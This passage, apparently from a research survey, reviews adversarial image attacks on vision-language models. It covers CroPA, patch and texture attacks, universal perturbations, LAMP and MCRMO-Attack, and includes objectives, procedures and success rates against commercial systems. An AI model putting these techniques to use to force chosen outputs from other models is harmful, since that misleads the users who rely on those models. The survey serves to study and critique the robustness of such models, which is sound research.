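| 200 unseen ImageNet categories | 40.8% | 58.8% | 66.6% |
| ObjectNet, a different dataset | 19.9% | 43.0% | 52.0% |

SPARK's success rate falls by 12.6 points on unseen categories, while PRAFAttack's falls by only 2.8. On ObjectNet, SPARK loses almost two-thirds of its success rate and PRAFAttack loses less than a third. PRAFAttack computes new gradients for every picture, whereas SPARK applies what it learned from other pictures. However, starting PRAFAttack from SPARK's output helps about as much on ObjectNet as on familiar categories.

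Fitting the surrogates too closely can also weaken the attack. When Shahgir and colleagues gave each of SPARK's four passes its own network, the training and validation losses improved, but its success rate on the victim models fell from 53.4 to 50.8 per cent.

Training also fixes the perturbation budget. Scaling or trimming SPARK's noise to 8/255 cut its success rate from 53.4 per cent to at most 5.3 per cent. A generator trained at 8/255 reached 22.1 per cent, almost the same as PRAFAttack's 22.5 per cent at that budget. Most of the drop therefore comes from the smaller budget, and about 17 points come from using a generator trained for a different budget.

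Shahgir and colleagues also tested the combined attack on newer commercial models, using PRAFAttack with five surrogate encoders and pictures from familiar categories. Starting from SPARK's noise raised the success rate from 31.9 to 36.8 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 69.1 to 72.1 on Claude Opus 5.5 and from 45.5 to 50.7 on Gemini 4 Argon. They did not retrain SPARK for the larger set of surrogates.

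## Keeping the attack effective when the text or surrounding images change

The user of a large vision-language model sets the task through the prompt. The same photograph may come with a request for a caption or a question about the weather, so an attacker may not know the task in advance. Attacks on the image encoder alone avoid this problem because the encoder never receives the prompt, but they give little control over the words the model writes. To force a chosen reply, an attacker usually has to optimise the image through the language model, whose output also depends on the prompt. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models* that images optimised in this way easily overfit a particular model or prompt.

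### Optimising against prompts that resist

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, introduced an attack called CroPA (Cross-Prompt Attack) to reduce this overfitting. Its targeted version tries to make the model give one fixed reply, by default "unknown", to every prompt about an altered image. Let T be the target reply and L a loss that is low when the model is likely to write T. A plain attack adds up the loss over k prompts:

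minimise Σᵢ L(f(x + δ, tᵢ), T) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

CroPA also changes the prompts, but in the opposite direction:

min over δ, max over η of L(f(x + δ, t + η), T), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here t is the prompt's embedding, the list of vectors into which the model converts the words, and η is a change to those vectors. The change η makes the target reply less likely, so δ has to become strong enough to produce it anyway. The optimisation runs as follows:

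1. Pick one of the prompts at random.
2. Take a gradient step on the image that lowers L, and trim the result to the budget.
3. After every N image steps, take a step on the prompt's embedding that raises L.
4. Return to step 1, keeping the changes made to each prompt so far.

At the end the attacker discards η. Only the altered image reaches the victim, together with whatever the user types.

The table shows the percentage of OpenFlamingo-9B's replies that were exactly "unknown" at a budget of 16/255. The general questions, such as whether any windows are visible, can be asked about any photograph, while each VQAv2 question was written for a particular one.

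| Attack | Prompts in optimisation | General questions | VQAv2 questions | Classification | Captioning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 24 | 39 | 21 | 5 | 22 |
| CroPA | 1 | 52 | 69 | 38 | 17 | 44 |
| Plain | 10 | 67 | 86 | 64 | 31 | 62 |
| CroPA | 10 | 92 | 98 | 70 | 34 | 74 |
| Plain | 100 | 70 | 85 | 57 | 29 | 60 |
| CroPA | 100 | 96 | 99 | 68 | 44 | 77 |

Using more than ten prompts doesn't improve the plain attack. It improves CroPA slightly, but CroPA with ten prompts already does better than the plain attack with a hundred. Captioning is the hardest task on OpenFlamingo but not on BLIP-2, where CroPA with ten prompts succeeded on 84 per cent of captioning prompts and 86 per cent overall. On OpenFlamingo, the mean success rate also varied with the target reply, from 55 per cent for "not sure" to 87 per cent for "metaphor", and neither the length nor the meaning of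 the target explains the pattern.

Luo and colleagues attribute the improvement to wider coverage of the embedding space. When they converted the altered vectors back into words, the nearest word was always the original one, so η reaches points between words that no typed prompt can. A variant that updates both image and prompt at every step also supports this explanation. About 500 steps into one run, the loss rose slightly while the success rate rose sharply, as one would expect if the altered prompts had become harder to overcome.

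CroPA also still works after some changes to the surrounding images. OpenFlamingo can take other images as worked examples before the one it is asked about. Adding two of these at test time lowered mean success only from 74 to 70 per cent, even though the perturbation had been optimised without any. Changing the attacked image or the model weakens the attack far more. When Luo and colleagues moved a perturbation to other images or to a very different model, success was close to zero, and it was only 8 per cent when they moved one from BLIP-2 to the related model InstructBLIP. In the notation used earlier, CroPA aims for ∀x ∃δ ∀t, for one model at a time.

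In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results, which took more than six hours on one graphics processor for 50 images, or about seven minutes each. They also raised the success rate by replacing the random noise used as the starting point. They had an image generator draw a picture of the target text, then optimised the initial perturbation to imitate that picture's features. This took 20 to 25 seconds per image. For tests on other images and models, they switched to the easier, untargeted goal.

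### Whether the test prompts are new

These results demonstrate transfer across prompts only if the test prompts differ from those used in the optimisation. Luo and colleagues print their prompts but do not describe a split between optimisation and test prompts. They list roughly 80 each for classification and captioning, so an attack that uses 100 prompts may have covered many of the test prompts. A split would not fully solve the problem, because the lists contain near-duplicates, such as a question about whether any bicycles are visible and another about whether the model notices a bicycle.

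This objection applies less to the single-prompt rows, because one prompt can match very few test prompts. In those rows, CroPA doubled the plain attack's mean success rate on OpenFlamingo and raised it from 34 to 60 per cent on BLIP-2. The advantage of using prompts that resist the attack therefore looks real, but the success rates above 90 per cent may partly reflect overlap between the prompts used to create the attack and those used to test it.

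The evidence for transfer across tasks is weaker. "How would you title this image in an exhibition?" counts as a classification prompt, while "How would you title this image for an art gallery?" counts as captioning. An attack optimised on the first has practically been optimised on the second too. Luo and colleagues do not report the decisive experiment, which would draw every optimisation prompt from one task and every test prompt from another.

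### One patch or texture for every prompt

CroPA needs the victim's gradients and a new optimisation for each image. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora’s Box*, set out to remove both requirements. Their attacker can only send images and prompts to the model and read its replies. The attack is a patch Δ that covers the same part of every image:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ,

where m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A small separate text encoder, g, converts the model's reply and the target text into vectors. The attacker then minimises the average of

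1 − cos(g(f(x′, t_k)), g(T))

over a set of images and over prompts t_k for K tasks, including classification, captioning and question answering.

The attack first uses queries to try random positions and patterns, and keeps the best combination. It then adds slight random noise to the patch and checks whether the replies, averaged over the tasks, come closer to the target than a set threshold. Each test yields +1 or −1. The attack weights the noise directions by how much the average result has changed since the previous step, because many of them would cancel out in a simple average. An improvement of 1 normally gives a weight of e (about 2.7), no change gives ln 3 (about 1.1), and the largest possible fall, of 2, gives 0.

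The patch has to work on new images, but the attacker optimizes it for all K tasks in advance. Success on those tasks shows that one patch can serve several planned uses, but doesn't show that it would work on a task nobody anticipated. The attacker also optimizes the patch by querying the victim model, and so has to repeat the process for each new model.

Keeping a patch in a fixed position makes the attack less effective. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) compares patches chosen for each image with patches shared by all images. At the same budget, the shared patches needed more queries and succeeded less often, because the regions that most affect a model's reply vary from image to image.

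*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, published in May 2026, combines ideas from CroPA and *Pandora's Box*. Its attack covers the whole image with a repeated tile of texture and uses a wavelet transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine detail, to limit the texture to chosen scales. It also adds the same vector to the embedding of every prompt. The attack estimates gradients for both changes from queries, and an extra term in the loss is meant to make the changes reinforce each other. The text half of the attack does not fit the stated threat model, because an attacker who can only query a model cannot add a vector to its word embeddings.

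The results are similarity scores between the model's reply and the target "I am sorry", not success rates. Clean photographs already score well above zero. On LLaVA with COCO images, the mean score was 0.356 for clean images and 0.883 under attack.

A test that removed one component at a time suggests that much of the attack's effect comes from the text. On general questions about pictures made by the image generator DALL-E 3, LLaVA scored 0.472 without an attack, 0.854 under the full attack and 0.438 with the texture alone. The texture did raise the captioning score, from 0.420 to 0.752.

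The paper describes its perturbations as transferable across tasks, but its experiments change only the dataset or the model. Classification, captioning and question answering appear throughout, with prompts taken from CroPA. When the attack moves from COCO to DALL-E 3 pictures, the score falls by exactly 0.045 on all four types of prompt, and when it moves to VQAv2, by 0.050. Perturbations computed on VQAv2 have the same scores, to three decimals, on both other datasets. Separate measurements would rarely agree this closely, so these numbers are poor evidence of how well the attack transfers.

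### Changing the caption as well as the image

Retrieval models compare a picture with a text, so an attacker can alter either or both. VLATTACK (2023) used a public pre-trained model to attack versions of it that others had fine-tuned for particular tasks. It made new changes for each image-text pair. Researchers later looked for changes that an attacker could reuse.

ETU, which Zhang, Huang and Bai published in 2024, computes one pattern for all images and does not change the text. To keep the pattern from depending on particular photographs, ETU trains it on blends of two random crops of a photograph, with another photograph added faintly enough that the original caption still fits. C-PGC, by Fang and colleagues, trains generators for both the image pattern and the text. Its text generator produces an ideal embedding, and the attack then looks for a real word close to it. *Hierarchical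 Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* criticises this last step because the nearest real word can be a poor match for the optimised embedding.

The hierarchical attack therefore chooses only real words. It masks each word in the training captions in turn and measures how far the caption's features move from those of the original caption and image. It takes the most influential words from each caption, inserts them into other captions, and keeps the ones that shift the meaning most. At test time it replaces one word in the sentence, either a random one or the most important.

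The attack builds the image pattern by pushing the features of altered images away from those of the clean images and their captions. Each update combines the current gradient with past gradients and with gradients computed a few steps ahead. Past gradients account for most of the improvement. Against CLIP ViT-L/14, the attack's success rate on finding text for an image was 39.3 per cent with the current gradient alone, 59.8 per cent with past gradients added (ordinary momentum), and 61.8 per cent with the look-ahead gradients as well.

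The next table gives success rates in per cent for attacks computed on CLIP ViT-B/16 and tested on Flickr30k. TCL is a retrieval model similar to ALBEF. The last three columns show the hierarchical attack with both parts and with each part alone. All three versions replace the most important word.

| Victim and search | ETU | C-PGC | Both parts | Image pattern only | Word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
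| CLIP ViT-L/14, text for an image | 20.9 | 37.3 | 61.8 | 36.8 | 32.0 |
| ALBEF, text for an image | 13.1 | 25.2 | 41.0 | 20.3 | 22.7 |
| TCL, text for an image | 18.6 | 43.8 | 52.4 | 24.3 | 35.3 |
| ALBEF, image for a text | 17.3 | 35.9 | 70.3 | 21.2 | 58.0 |
| TCL, image for a text | 21.6 | 59.3 | 77.0 | 24.4 | 69.1 |

When a user searches for an image with text, the replaced word accounts for most of the attack's effect on ALBEF and TCL. But replacing the most important word in the query changes what the user is asking for. If a search for a dog on a beach becomes a search for something else on a beach, a model that returns a different picture may be working correctly. These figures therefore overstate how badly the attack disrupts the model.

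The paper lists four tasks but describes only three: retrieval, captioning and visual grounding. Captioning is the clearest test of transfer, because the dataset, the victim model and the task all differ from those used to compute the pattern. The captioning model also receives no caption that the attacker could alter. A pattern computed on CLIP ViT-B/16 lowered the CIDEr score of BLIP, a predecessor of BLIP-2, from 131.4 to 106.6 on COCO. This is a relative drop of 18.9 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent for ETU and 10.7 per cent for C-PGC. With ALBEF as the surrogate, the lead over ETU shrank to less than one percentage point.

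The attack looks much stronger on visual grounding, where it lowered the accuracy of a version of ALBEF from 51.2 to 32.9 per cent on the RefCOCO+ dataset. ETU lowered it only to 48.5 and C-PGC to 41.6. But the attacker again replaces a word, this time in the phrase describing what the model should find. According to *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, phrases in the related RefCOCO dataset average 3.57 words. Replacing one of them can easily make the phrase describe a different object, or nothing in the picture.

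### Altering only some of several images

A model such as Mantis-CLIP can take in all the pictures on a web page. An attacker who placed an advertisement there would control only one or two of them, and would not know their position or the user's question. LAMP, the attack by Ishmam and colleagues, is designed for this situation. It learns a small fixed set of patterns, normally two, and adds them to some of the images.

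Ishmam and colleagues compute the patterns on Mantis-CLIP with 17,000 training examples. Three terms of the loss make the correct answer less likely and push the language model's internal states and attention away from their clean values. A fourth, "contagious" term increases attention from the clean images and the text to the altered images, so that the disturbance spreads. A fifth term reduces attention from image tokens to labels such as "image 1", which makes the attack depend less on position.

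How much the contagious term contributes is unclear. On the Mantis-Eval benchmark, the full attack succeeded in 73.4 per cent of cases. Without the term, it succeeded in 70.3 per cent in the paper's main comparison of loss terms but 61.1 per cent in a later analysis. The position of the attacked images still matters somewhat. The attack worked best on the first two images, slightly less well on the last two, and worst on the first and last.

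Across five benchmarks and seven models, LAMP's success rate averaged 75.8 per cent, compared with 56.3 per cent for the strongest earlier attack in each case. On Mantis-CLIP, the patch from *Pandora's Box* succeeded between 26.6 and 65.5 per cent of the time, a few points more than X-Transfer on every benchmark. However, any wrong answer counts as a success, and Ishmam and colleagues do not report how often the models are wrong without an attack. A model that is often wrong anyway would therefore seem easy to attack. This may be why LAMP appears to do better on Qwen-VL-Chat, at 79.9 per cent, than on its own surrogate, at 71.9 per cent.

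NLVR2, one of the five benchmarks, shows why the missing baseline matters. The model must judge whether a statement about two photographs is true or false, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. LAMP's 52.7 per cent on Mantis-CLIP is close to that, which is consistent with an attack that destroys the visual information without steering the model towards wrong answers. Each question has only two photographs, so two patterns can cover every image, which makes this benchmark a poor test of whether the disturbance spreads to clean images.

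Ishmam and colleagues describe three of the benchmarks, Mantis-Eval, BLINK and MVBench, as held out. Their images and questions are new, but the task is still question answering, which the training examples also involve. Captioning is a greater change, and LAMP scores 72.6 per cent on it with Mantis-CLIP, compared with 23.2 for X-Transfer. The paper defines this score in two incompatible ways, as based on CIDEr in a table caption and as similarity to the target reply "Unknown" in the accompanying text. If the score is based on CIDEr, LAMP severely damages captions in general, but if it measures similarity to "Unknown", LAMP pushes captions towards that word and the score is not comparable with X-Transfer's relative drop.

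## What generality costs the attacker

An attack that ignores the task, or adds one pattern to every picture, gives up information that a more specialised attack could use. Measuring how much this weakens the attack requires comparing two attacks that change the pixels by the same amount and differ only in whether they use that information. Few published comparisons meet both conditions.

### The price of ignoring the task

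Pulfer and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison between task-independent and task-specific attacks. They trained two small heads, one for classification and one for segmentation, on top of DINOv2, an image encoder that learned from pictures without labels or captions. They kept the encoder frozen and used photographs from PascalVOC, a standard collection of everyday scenes. All the attacks had the same distortion budget and full access to the encoder. Only the task-specific attacks could also use a head's parameters, which is the difference the experiment tests.

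The task-agnostic attack uses a cosine loss like VEAttack's, with one addition. It averages the encoder's features over a sample of images and subtracts this average, μ, from both vectors:

minimise cos(f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ) over δ.

Subtracting the average matters when all feature vectors share a large common part. Suppose the clean features are (10, 1), the altered ones (10, −1) and the average (10, 0). The raw cosine is 0.98, as if almost nothing had changed, while the centred cosine is −1. In practice, Pulfer and colleagues found that centring helped the attack only slightly, lowering accuracy under attack by 0.2 to 3.0 points on four encoders.

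They set the distortion by peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared change in the pixel values. A higher PSNR means a fainter change. At the 40 dB used in the main tests, the root-mean-square change is 2.55 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the attack never changes a value by more than 8.

To compare attacks across tasks, they define relative efficiency as

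η = 100 × (s_agnostic − s_clean) / (s_specific − s_clean),

where s is the task's score. An attack with no effect has an efficiency of 0 per cent, and one that does as much harm as the task-specific attack has 100 per cent. The table gives the scores on two sizes of DINOv2, with the efficiency in brackets.

| Attack | ViT-S, classification accuracy | ViT-S, segmentation mIoU | ViT-B, classification accuracy | ViT-B, segmentation mIoU |
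|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Task-agnostic, class token | 7.9 (92%) | 19.2 (86%) | 11.8 (88%) | 23.5 (80%) |
| Task-agnostic, patch tokens | 0.1 (100%) | 11.6 (97%) | 0.0 (100%) | 7.5 (102%) |
| Task-agnostic, both | 2.0 (98%) | 13.3 (94%) | 2.1 (98%) | 11.8 (96%) |
| Specific to classification | 0.0 (100%) | 19.8 (85%) | 0.0 (100%) | 14.1 (93%) |
| Specific to segmentation | 40.6 (58%) | 9.2 (100%) | 43.9 (55%) | 8.9 (100%) |

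The task-agnostic attack is almost as effective as a task-specific one when it targets the patch tokens. On ViT-S, it lowers the segmentation score by 69.8 points, compared with 72.2 for the attack designed for segmentation.

Generality probably weakens the attack slightly more than these ratios indicate. An attacker who knows the head can always run the task-agnostic attack too, so the 102 per cent on ViT-B means that the segmentation attack had not found the best perturbation. Both attacks also leave classification accuracy near zero, so the ratio cannot show which would do better at a smaller budget.

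The task-specific attacks do not transfer equally well between tasks. On ViT-S, the classification attack does 85 per cent of the possible damage to segmentation, but the segmentation attack does only 58 per cent of the possible damage to classification. This may be because segmentation scores count a whole region as wrong if its label is wrong, even when its outline is correct. In example images from Pulfer and colleagues, the classification attack often leaves an object's outline almost intact and changes only its label, for instance from "bus" to "train".

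The attacker also has to pick a suitable layer. Attacking the patch tokens of the last of ViT-S's twelve layers reduced classification accuracy to 0.1 per cent. Attacking the first layer reduced it to 49.9 per cent, and attacking the fifth reduced it only to 72.6 per cent. Pulfer and colleagues do not explain why attacks on the middle layers are weaker.

DINOv2 may be a favourable case for the task-agnostic attack, which was much less effective than the task-specific ones on two other families of encoders, MAE and I-JEPA. The loss in effectiveness also depends on the task. It was large for LLaVA on VQAv2, where VEAttack could not stop the model from guessing correctly.

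Pulfer and colleagues also tested their attack on other tasks, but did not compare it with task-specific attacks there, so these results don't measure how much less effective the general attack is. In searches for photographs of Oxford buildings, mean average precision on the easy queries fell from 82.1 to 0.6 with ViT-S and from 85.2 to 7.4 with ViT-G, the largest DINOv2 model. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet's categories, fell from 55.95 to 0.03 per cent.

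### When the victim has a different encoder

Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks on general features transferred to other encoders no better than attacks on one head. Across 18 encoders at 40 dB, both kinds transferred only occasionally, and transfer was unreliable even between two sizes of the same encoder.

Pulfer and colleagues then raised the distortion to 32 dB, a root-mean-square change of 6.4, and tested DINOv2 with perturbations computed on another encoder, iBOT. DINOv2's accuracy was 90.5 per cent on clean images. With ordinary projected gradient descent, it fell to 85.5 per cent under the task-agnostic attack and 83.1 per cent under the classification attack. With SIA, an optimiser that randomly transforms parts of the image to avoid overfitting the surrogate, it fell to 39.2 and 42.1 per cent. The choice of optimiser therefore affected accuracy much more than whether the loss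 used the task.

More often, the victim downloads a public encoder and fine-tunes it. Pulfer and colleagues tested LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small added matrices, and full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The attacker computes the perturbations on the original encoder at 40 dB. The table shows the remaining accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet categories.

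| Encoder | Attack | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Task-agnostic | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| DINOv2 | Task-specific | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | Task-agnostic | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MAE | Task-specific | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | Task-agnostic | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| MSN | Task-specific | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

LoRA gives almost no protection, while full fine-tuning removes most of the threat. The task-agnostic attack is weaker than the task-specific one. It leaves accuracy 5 to 10 points higher after LoRA, and after full fine-tuning about 10 points higher on MAE and 9 on MSN. The paper does not report clean accuracy for the fine-tuned models, but the 92.4 per cent accuracy under attack is above the 90.5 per cent that DINOv2 scored on clean images before fine-tuning, so the attack can have done little damage.

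AdvEncoder's universal patterns, by contrast, still worked after full fine-tuning. But Zhou and colleagues used much smaller encoders and let their patterns change pixel values by up to 10, about four times the typical change at 40 dB. The larger distortion alone could explain much of the difference in results.

### Why one pattern has less room

Let Lᵢ(δ) be the damage that perturbation δ does to picture i. For any n pictures,

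max_δ (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ(δ) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ max_δᵢ Lᵢ(δᵢ).

The left-hand side uses one pattern for all n pictures, while the right-hand side allows a different pattern for each. The right-hand side can never be smaller, because a per-image attacker can use the same pattern n times.

The size of the gap depends on how much the gradients differ between pictures. For a small budget, the damage to a picture is roughly the gradient of its loss multiplied by the perturbation. In an invented example, two pictures have two pixel values each and gradients of (3, 2) and (3, −1), and the budget lets the attacker change each value by at most 1. A per-image attacker raises both values in the first picture, for a damage of 5, and raises one value and lowers the other in the second, for a damage of 4. The average is 4.5. The best shared pattern raises both values and does damage of 5 and 2, an average of 3.5. Matching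 the per-image attacker would take a budget about 1.3 times as large.

### Steering commercial models with one pattern

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Make Anything Match Your Target*, measured this gap on commercial models. Their MCRMO-Attack computes one pattern for each target picture. Added to any other picture, the pattern should make a model describe the target instead. They name three difficulties in adapting per-image attacks to this purpose, and the design has a remedy for each:

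- **Unstable guidance.** Per-image attacks compare a random crop of the altered picture with a random crop of the target at every step. A universal attack also draws a random source picture, so the gradient depends heavily on the draw. MCRMO-Attack uses four random crops of the target, which cuts the variance due to the target crop to a quarter, and a fifth centred where the surrogate's attention is strongest.
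- **Unreliable matching.** A shared pattern cannot rely on the details of any one picture, so many patches have no sensible counterpart in the target. The attack gives each patch a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(−r/0.2)), where r is its highest cosine similarity to the target's features. A patch with r = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.73, and one with r = −0.2 gets 0.27. A further term keeps poorly matched patches close to their original features.
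- **Sensitivity to the starting point.** With only 20 source pictures per target, the optimisation easily fits their peculiarities. Lu and colleagues therefore learn a common starting pattern beforehand. In each of 125 rounds they attack 16 targets for five steps each, then move the starting pattern towards the average result.

They used 100 target pictures from COCO and a budget of 16/255. They judged success much as in Sun and colleagues' comparison, with the same lenient threshold of 0.3. The next table gives success rates in per cent on the 20 pictures used to compute each pattern ("seen") and on 30 others ("new").

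| Attack | GPT-4o, seen | GPT-4o, new | Gemini 2.0, seen | Gemini 2.0, new | Claude Sonnet 4.5, seen | Claude Sonnet 4.5, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, per image | 91.2 | 3.4 | 80.3 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 2.6 |
| FOA-Attack, per image | 93.0 | 3.3 | 85.4 | 3.1 | 18.0 | 2.6 |
| FOA-Attack adapted to one pattern | 66.7 | 38.0 | 61.3 | 36.8 | 13.8 | 8.7 |
| UnivIntruder, one pattern | 15.0 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
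| MCRMO-Attack, one pattern | 85.5 | 61.7 | 75.5 | 56.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

The per-image attacks score low on new pictures because each pattern was made for a different picture. A per-image attacker would instead compute a new pattern for each picture and, on GPT-4o, could expect to succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The universal attacker succeeds on 61.7 per cent of new pictures. Using one pattern for every picture therefore lowers the success rate by about 31 percentage points on GPT-4o, 29 on Gemini 2.0 and 2 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where every method mostly fails.

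The comparison between FOA-Attack and MCRMO-Attack is nearly fair, because both have the same budget, follow the same protocol with an ensemble of public surrogate encoders, and have no access to the victim model's parameters. They differ in whether the attacker has the picture being attacked. UnivIntruder is harder to compare because its target is a text prompt instead of a picture.

On GPT-4o, only 7.5 of the 31 points come from sharing a pattern among 20 pictures. The rest come from applying the pattern to new pictures, and this part shrinks as the number of source pictures grows. With 2, 5, 10 and 20 source pictures, success on new pictures was 9.0, 27.0, 42.3 and 61.7 per cent, while success on the source pictures was 95.0, 98.0, 87.0 and 85.5 per cent. Success on new pictures was still rising steeply at 20, so the 31 points partly reflect a shortage of source pictures.

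On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shared pattern beats the per-image attacks even on seen pictures, by 25.0 to 18.0 per cent. This is consistent with the inequality, which concerns the loss on the surrogates. A pattern that has to work on 20 pictures may overfit the surrogates less and so transfer better to an unknown victim model.

The universal attack keeps a smaller share of the per-image attack's success rate when success requires more detail. Lu and colleagues also counted how many of three keywords for the target appeared in GPT-4o's description. At least one appeared for 84.1 per cent of pictures under FOA-Attack, the per-image attack, and for 52.0 per cent of new pictures under MCRMO-Attack, the universal one. All three appeared for 20.1 and 9.9 per cent, respectively. The universal attack's rate is therefore 62 per cent of the per-image rate when one keyword is enough and 49 per cent when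 all three are required.

Some remedies help more than others. On GPT-4o, the adapted FOA-Attack had a success rate of 38.0 per cent on new pictures. Adding the extra crops raised this to 51.0 per cent, then the patch weights raised it to 52.0 and the learned starting pattern to 61.7. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding the patch weights to the crops lowered the success rate from 11.7 per cent to 10.0.

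### Errors and chosen targets

The 31-point gap applies to targeted attacks. It may not hold for untargeted ones, because a shared pattern has to meet different requirements for each aim. X-Transfer, by Huang and colleagues, can be used to compare the two because its untargeted and targeted versions have the same budget and surrogates.

X-Transfer lost little effectiveness on CLIP when it had to aim for a target text. With 64 surrogates, the untargeted attack reduced zero-shot accuracy by 75.6 per cent in relative terms, and the targeted attack succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time. These measures differ, but any image that CLIP assigns to the target text is also misclassified. A shared target may even help a single pattern work on many images, because it pushes them all towards the same text, while the untargeted loss starts from a different point for each image. That would also fit the results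 on complete models, where the targeted patterns damaged captions more than the untargeted ones on three of the four.

The difference between untargeted and targeted attacks is much larger when the attack is made for a single image. At the same budget, Zini and colleagues nearly always changed a description's meaning, but on most pairs of images they failed to make a model describe the chosen second picture. This is a harder test than making CLIP choose a particular short label, so how much harder a targeted attack is depends heavily on how much of the target has to appear in the output.

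### Small and large budgets

Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma, which joins the SigLIP image encoder to a language model. They varied the distortion but kept the attacker's access fixed, using only SigLIP for the attack. The question columns show accuracy on VQAv2 by type of answer.

| PSNR | Root-mean-square change, out of 255 | COCO captions, CIDEr | Number | Yes/no | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
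| No attack | 0 | 131.4 | 72.5 | 95.9 | 76.9 |
| 45 dB | 1.4 | 33.0 | 50.6 | 83.4 | 53.4 |
| 40 dB | 2.6 | 16.4 | 38.7 | 76.0 | 41.6 |
| 35 dB | 4.5 | 3.6 | 25.6 | 67.5 | 28.5 |

The faintest perturbation cuts the captioning score by 75 per cent, and roughly tripling the distortion cuts it by 97 per cent. Disrupting answers to open questions takes more distortion. The attack is least effective on yes/no questions, whose answers are the easiest to guess.

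A universal pattern needs more distortion than one made for a single image. In *One Perturbation is Enough*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested their C-PGC attack on retrieval models with different limits on distortion. The success rate fell sharply at 4/255, which they attribute to the pattern being too faint to work on varied images. The success rate rose more slowly between 12/255 and 16/255, so they chose 12/255.

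Even at 12/255, a C-PGC pattern computed on BLIP lowered the CIDEr score of BLIP's captions from 133.3 to 62.5, a drop of 53 per cent. The per-image attack on PaliGemma did more harm with a far smaller change. The models differ, and each experiment tested only one kind of attack, so these figures do not measure how much extra budget a shared pattern needs. They are, however, consistent with the simple example above, in which a shared pattern needs a larger budget to do the same damage.

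### Paying for each picture or in advance

Universal attacks, like generators, replace the cost of optimising each picture, which took VEAttack several hours for a whole dataset, with a cost paid in advance. If a universal attack makes P passes over M pictures and a per-image attack takes K steps per picture, the universal attack becomes cheaper after about

N* = P × M / K pictures,

provided that each gradient costs the same.

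*Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes computing a universal pattern in three passes over 200,000 ImageNet photographs. This takes as much computation as attacking about 6,000 pictures individually with 100 steps each, so the universal pattern saves computation only beyond that number. X-Transfer makes one pass over the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, which is equivalent to about 12,800 individual attacks if those use the same number of encoders at each step. An untargeted pattern of this kind has to be computed only once.

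MCRMO-Attack needs a new pattern for each target, but each pattern takes much less computation. In the algorithm as Lu and colleagues write it, one pass updates the pattern 100 times, once for each combination of 20 pictures and five crops. The full 300 passes therefore take 30,000 updates, as many as 100 per-image attacks of 300 steps each.

Learning the starting pattern moves more of this computation to the beginning. With a learned pattern, 50 passes gave a success rate of 54.7 per cent on new pictures with GPT-4o, slightly more than the 52.0 per cent from 300 passes without one. Learning the pattern takes 125 × 16 × 5 = 10,000 passes, and each target then needs 250 fewer, so the attacker uses fewer passes overall when there are more than 40 targets.

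## How generality across datasets and tasks is measured

Researchers usually test a general attack by running it on several datasets and tasks, computing a success rate or relative drop in performance for each, and averaging the results. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (November 2026), for example, measures image-text retrieval on Flickr30k in both directions, on three models other than the one used to compute the perturbations, and averages the six success rates. It then tests the altered images on models for visual grounding and captioning, and reports those results separately. X-TransferBench likewise produces one figure for each dataset and task.

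### Success on the same image

Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 per cent of images in captioning and 50 per cent in question answering. It may have fooled both tasks on the same half of the images, or each task on a different half, so that no image fooled both. The joint success rate, which is the share of images on which one perturbation succeeds at every task, distinguishes these cases. For T tasks with success rates p₁ to p_T, it must lie within these limits:

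max(0, p₁ + … + p_T − (T − 1)) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(p₁, …, p_T).

If an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time on each of four tasks, the joint success rate for all four is between 60 and 90 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is between 0 and 50 per cent.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, built a benchmark called CrossVLAD to measure this rate. It contains 3,000 COCO photographs, and in each one the attacker has to make a model mistake one object for another, such as a cat for a dog. There are 79 such changes. No photograph contains an object of the target category beforehand, and the object under attack fills between 10 and 50 per cent of the picture. The same altered photograph then goes through four tasks on one model:

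- captioning, where the caption has to mention the target category and not the original one;
- object detection, where the model has to report an object of the target category in the original object's place;
- region categorisation, where the model has to give the target category when asked what a marked region contains;
- object localisation, where the model has to mark the original object when asked to find the target category.

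CTSR-4 is the share of photographs on which the attack succeeds at all four tasks, and CTSR-3 is the share on which it succeeds at three or more.

Zhao and colleagues also designed an attack for this benchmark, CRAFT, which does not use the output of any task. It selects the image tokens that cover the object and moves them towards the text vector of the target category and away from the text vectors of all other categories. The table compares CRAFT with attacks that each use the training loss of one task, and with MF-ii, which imitates the features of a picture of the target. The attack that uses the captioning loss is a baseline called Attack-Bard. The attacked model is Florence-2, which performs all four tasks in response to different instructions, and the perturbation budget is 16/255. All figures are percentages. The averages and the "if independent" column are calculated from the four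 rates.

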